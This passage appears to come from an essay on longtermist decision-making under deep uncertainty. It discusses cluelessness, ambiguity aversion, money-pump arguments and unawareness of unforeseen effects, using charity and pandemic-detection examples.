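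Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) considers a rule that permits any option unless another is better on every probability in the range. He argues that once long-run effects count, people who follow this rule may not even be able to say that giving to the Against Malaria Foundation is better than giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. The malaria charity does far more visible good, but its effects on population and politics over the following centuries could be much larger, and could be good or bad.

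The foundation could avoid the deadlock if it judged each strategy by the bottom of its range. It would then choose the network, since 1 is more than 0.64. This is a form of ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds. People show it when they would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that under general conditions ambiguity-averse people will give up, for no gain, something they could have kept. Unlike many earlier arguments, theirs doesn't rely on the assumption that rational people expect to choose rationally even after an irrational choice. If they are right, the foundation needs a better reason to choose the network than dislike of the reform's uncertain odds.

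Anthony DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that the problem is worse because nobody has thought of many of the effects that matter. Engineers in the 1930s welcomed chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants. They could not have given a range of probabilities for damage to the ozone layer, because nobody had thought of that possibility. DiGiovanni calls this unawareness. If the effects nobody has thought of could be larger than the known ones, the plausible range for a strategy's total value may run from very bad to very good. He concludes that concern for everyone's welfare, whenever they live, may then give no reason to prefer one strategy to another.

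One reply is that people can ignore unknown effects because they are as likely to be good as bad. This works for the stranger crossing the road, but a strategy's unknown effects can be more likely to be bad than good, or the reverse, for reasons nobody has noticed. For example, almost any new chemical released in huge quantities is more likely to harm an ecosystem than to improve it, even if nobody knows how yet.

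Another reply is that people have to act anyway, and a best guess is better than none. Forecasters who commit to exact numbers beat chance when predicting a few years ahead, but that record gives little support to guesses about the next thousand years. Two careful people could make opposite guesses about that period without either having made a mistake.

Preventing extinction has some advantage here because its main effect, that people continue to exist, is large and easy to predict, whereas most of a reform's benefits depend on centuries of politics. This advantage rests on the belief that survival is good on balance, which Pettigrew's argument challenges. Keeping options open is also attractive because later generations may discover effects that people today have missed. But it helps only if they are likely to use that knowledge well, which also requires a forecast about the distant future.

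A funder could also set aside the effects she can't assess and decide based on the rest. She would then judge the detection network by the outbreaks it catches in the next few decades, much as Shulman and Thornley judge their package. But if she sets aside the far future because she can't predict it, she can't also multiply the network's benefits by 10^16 future lives.
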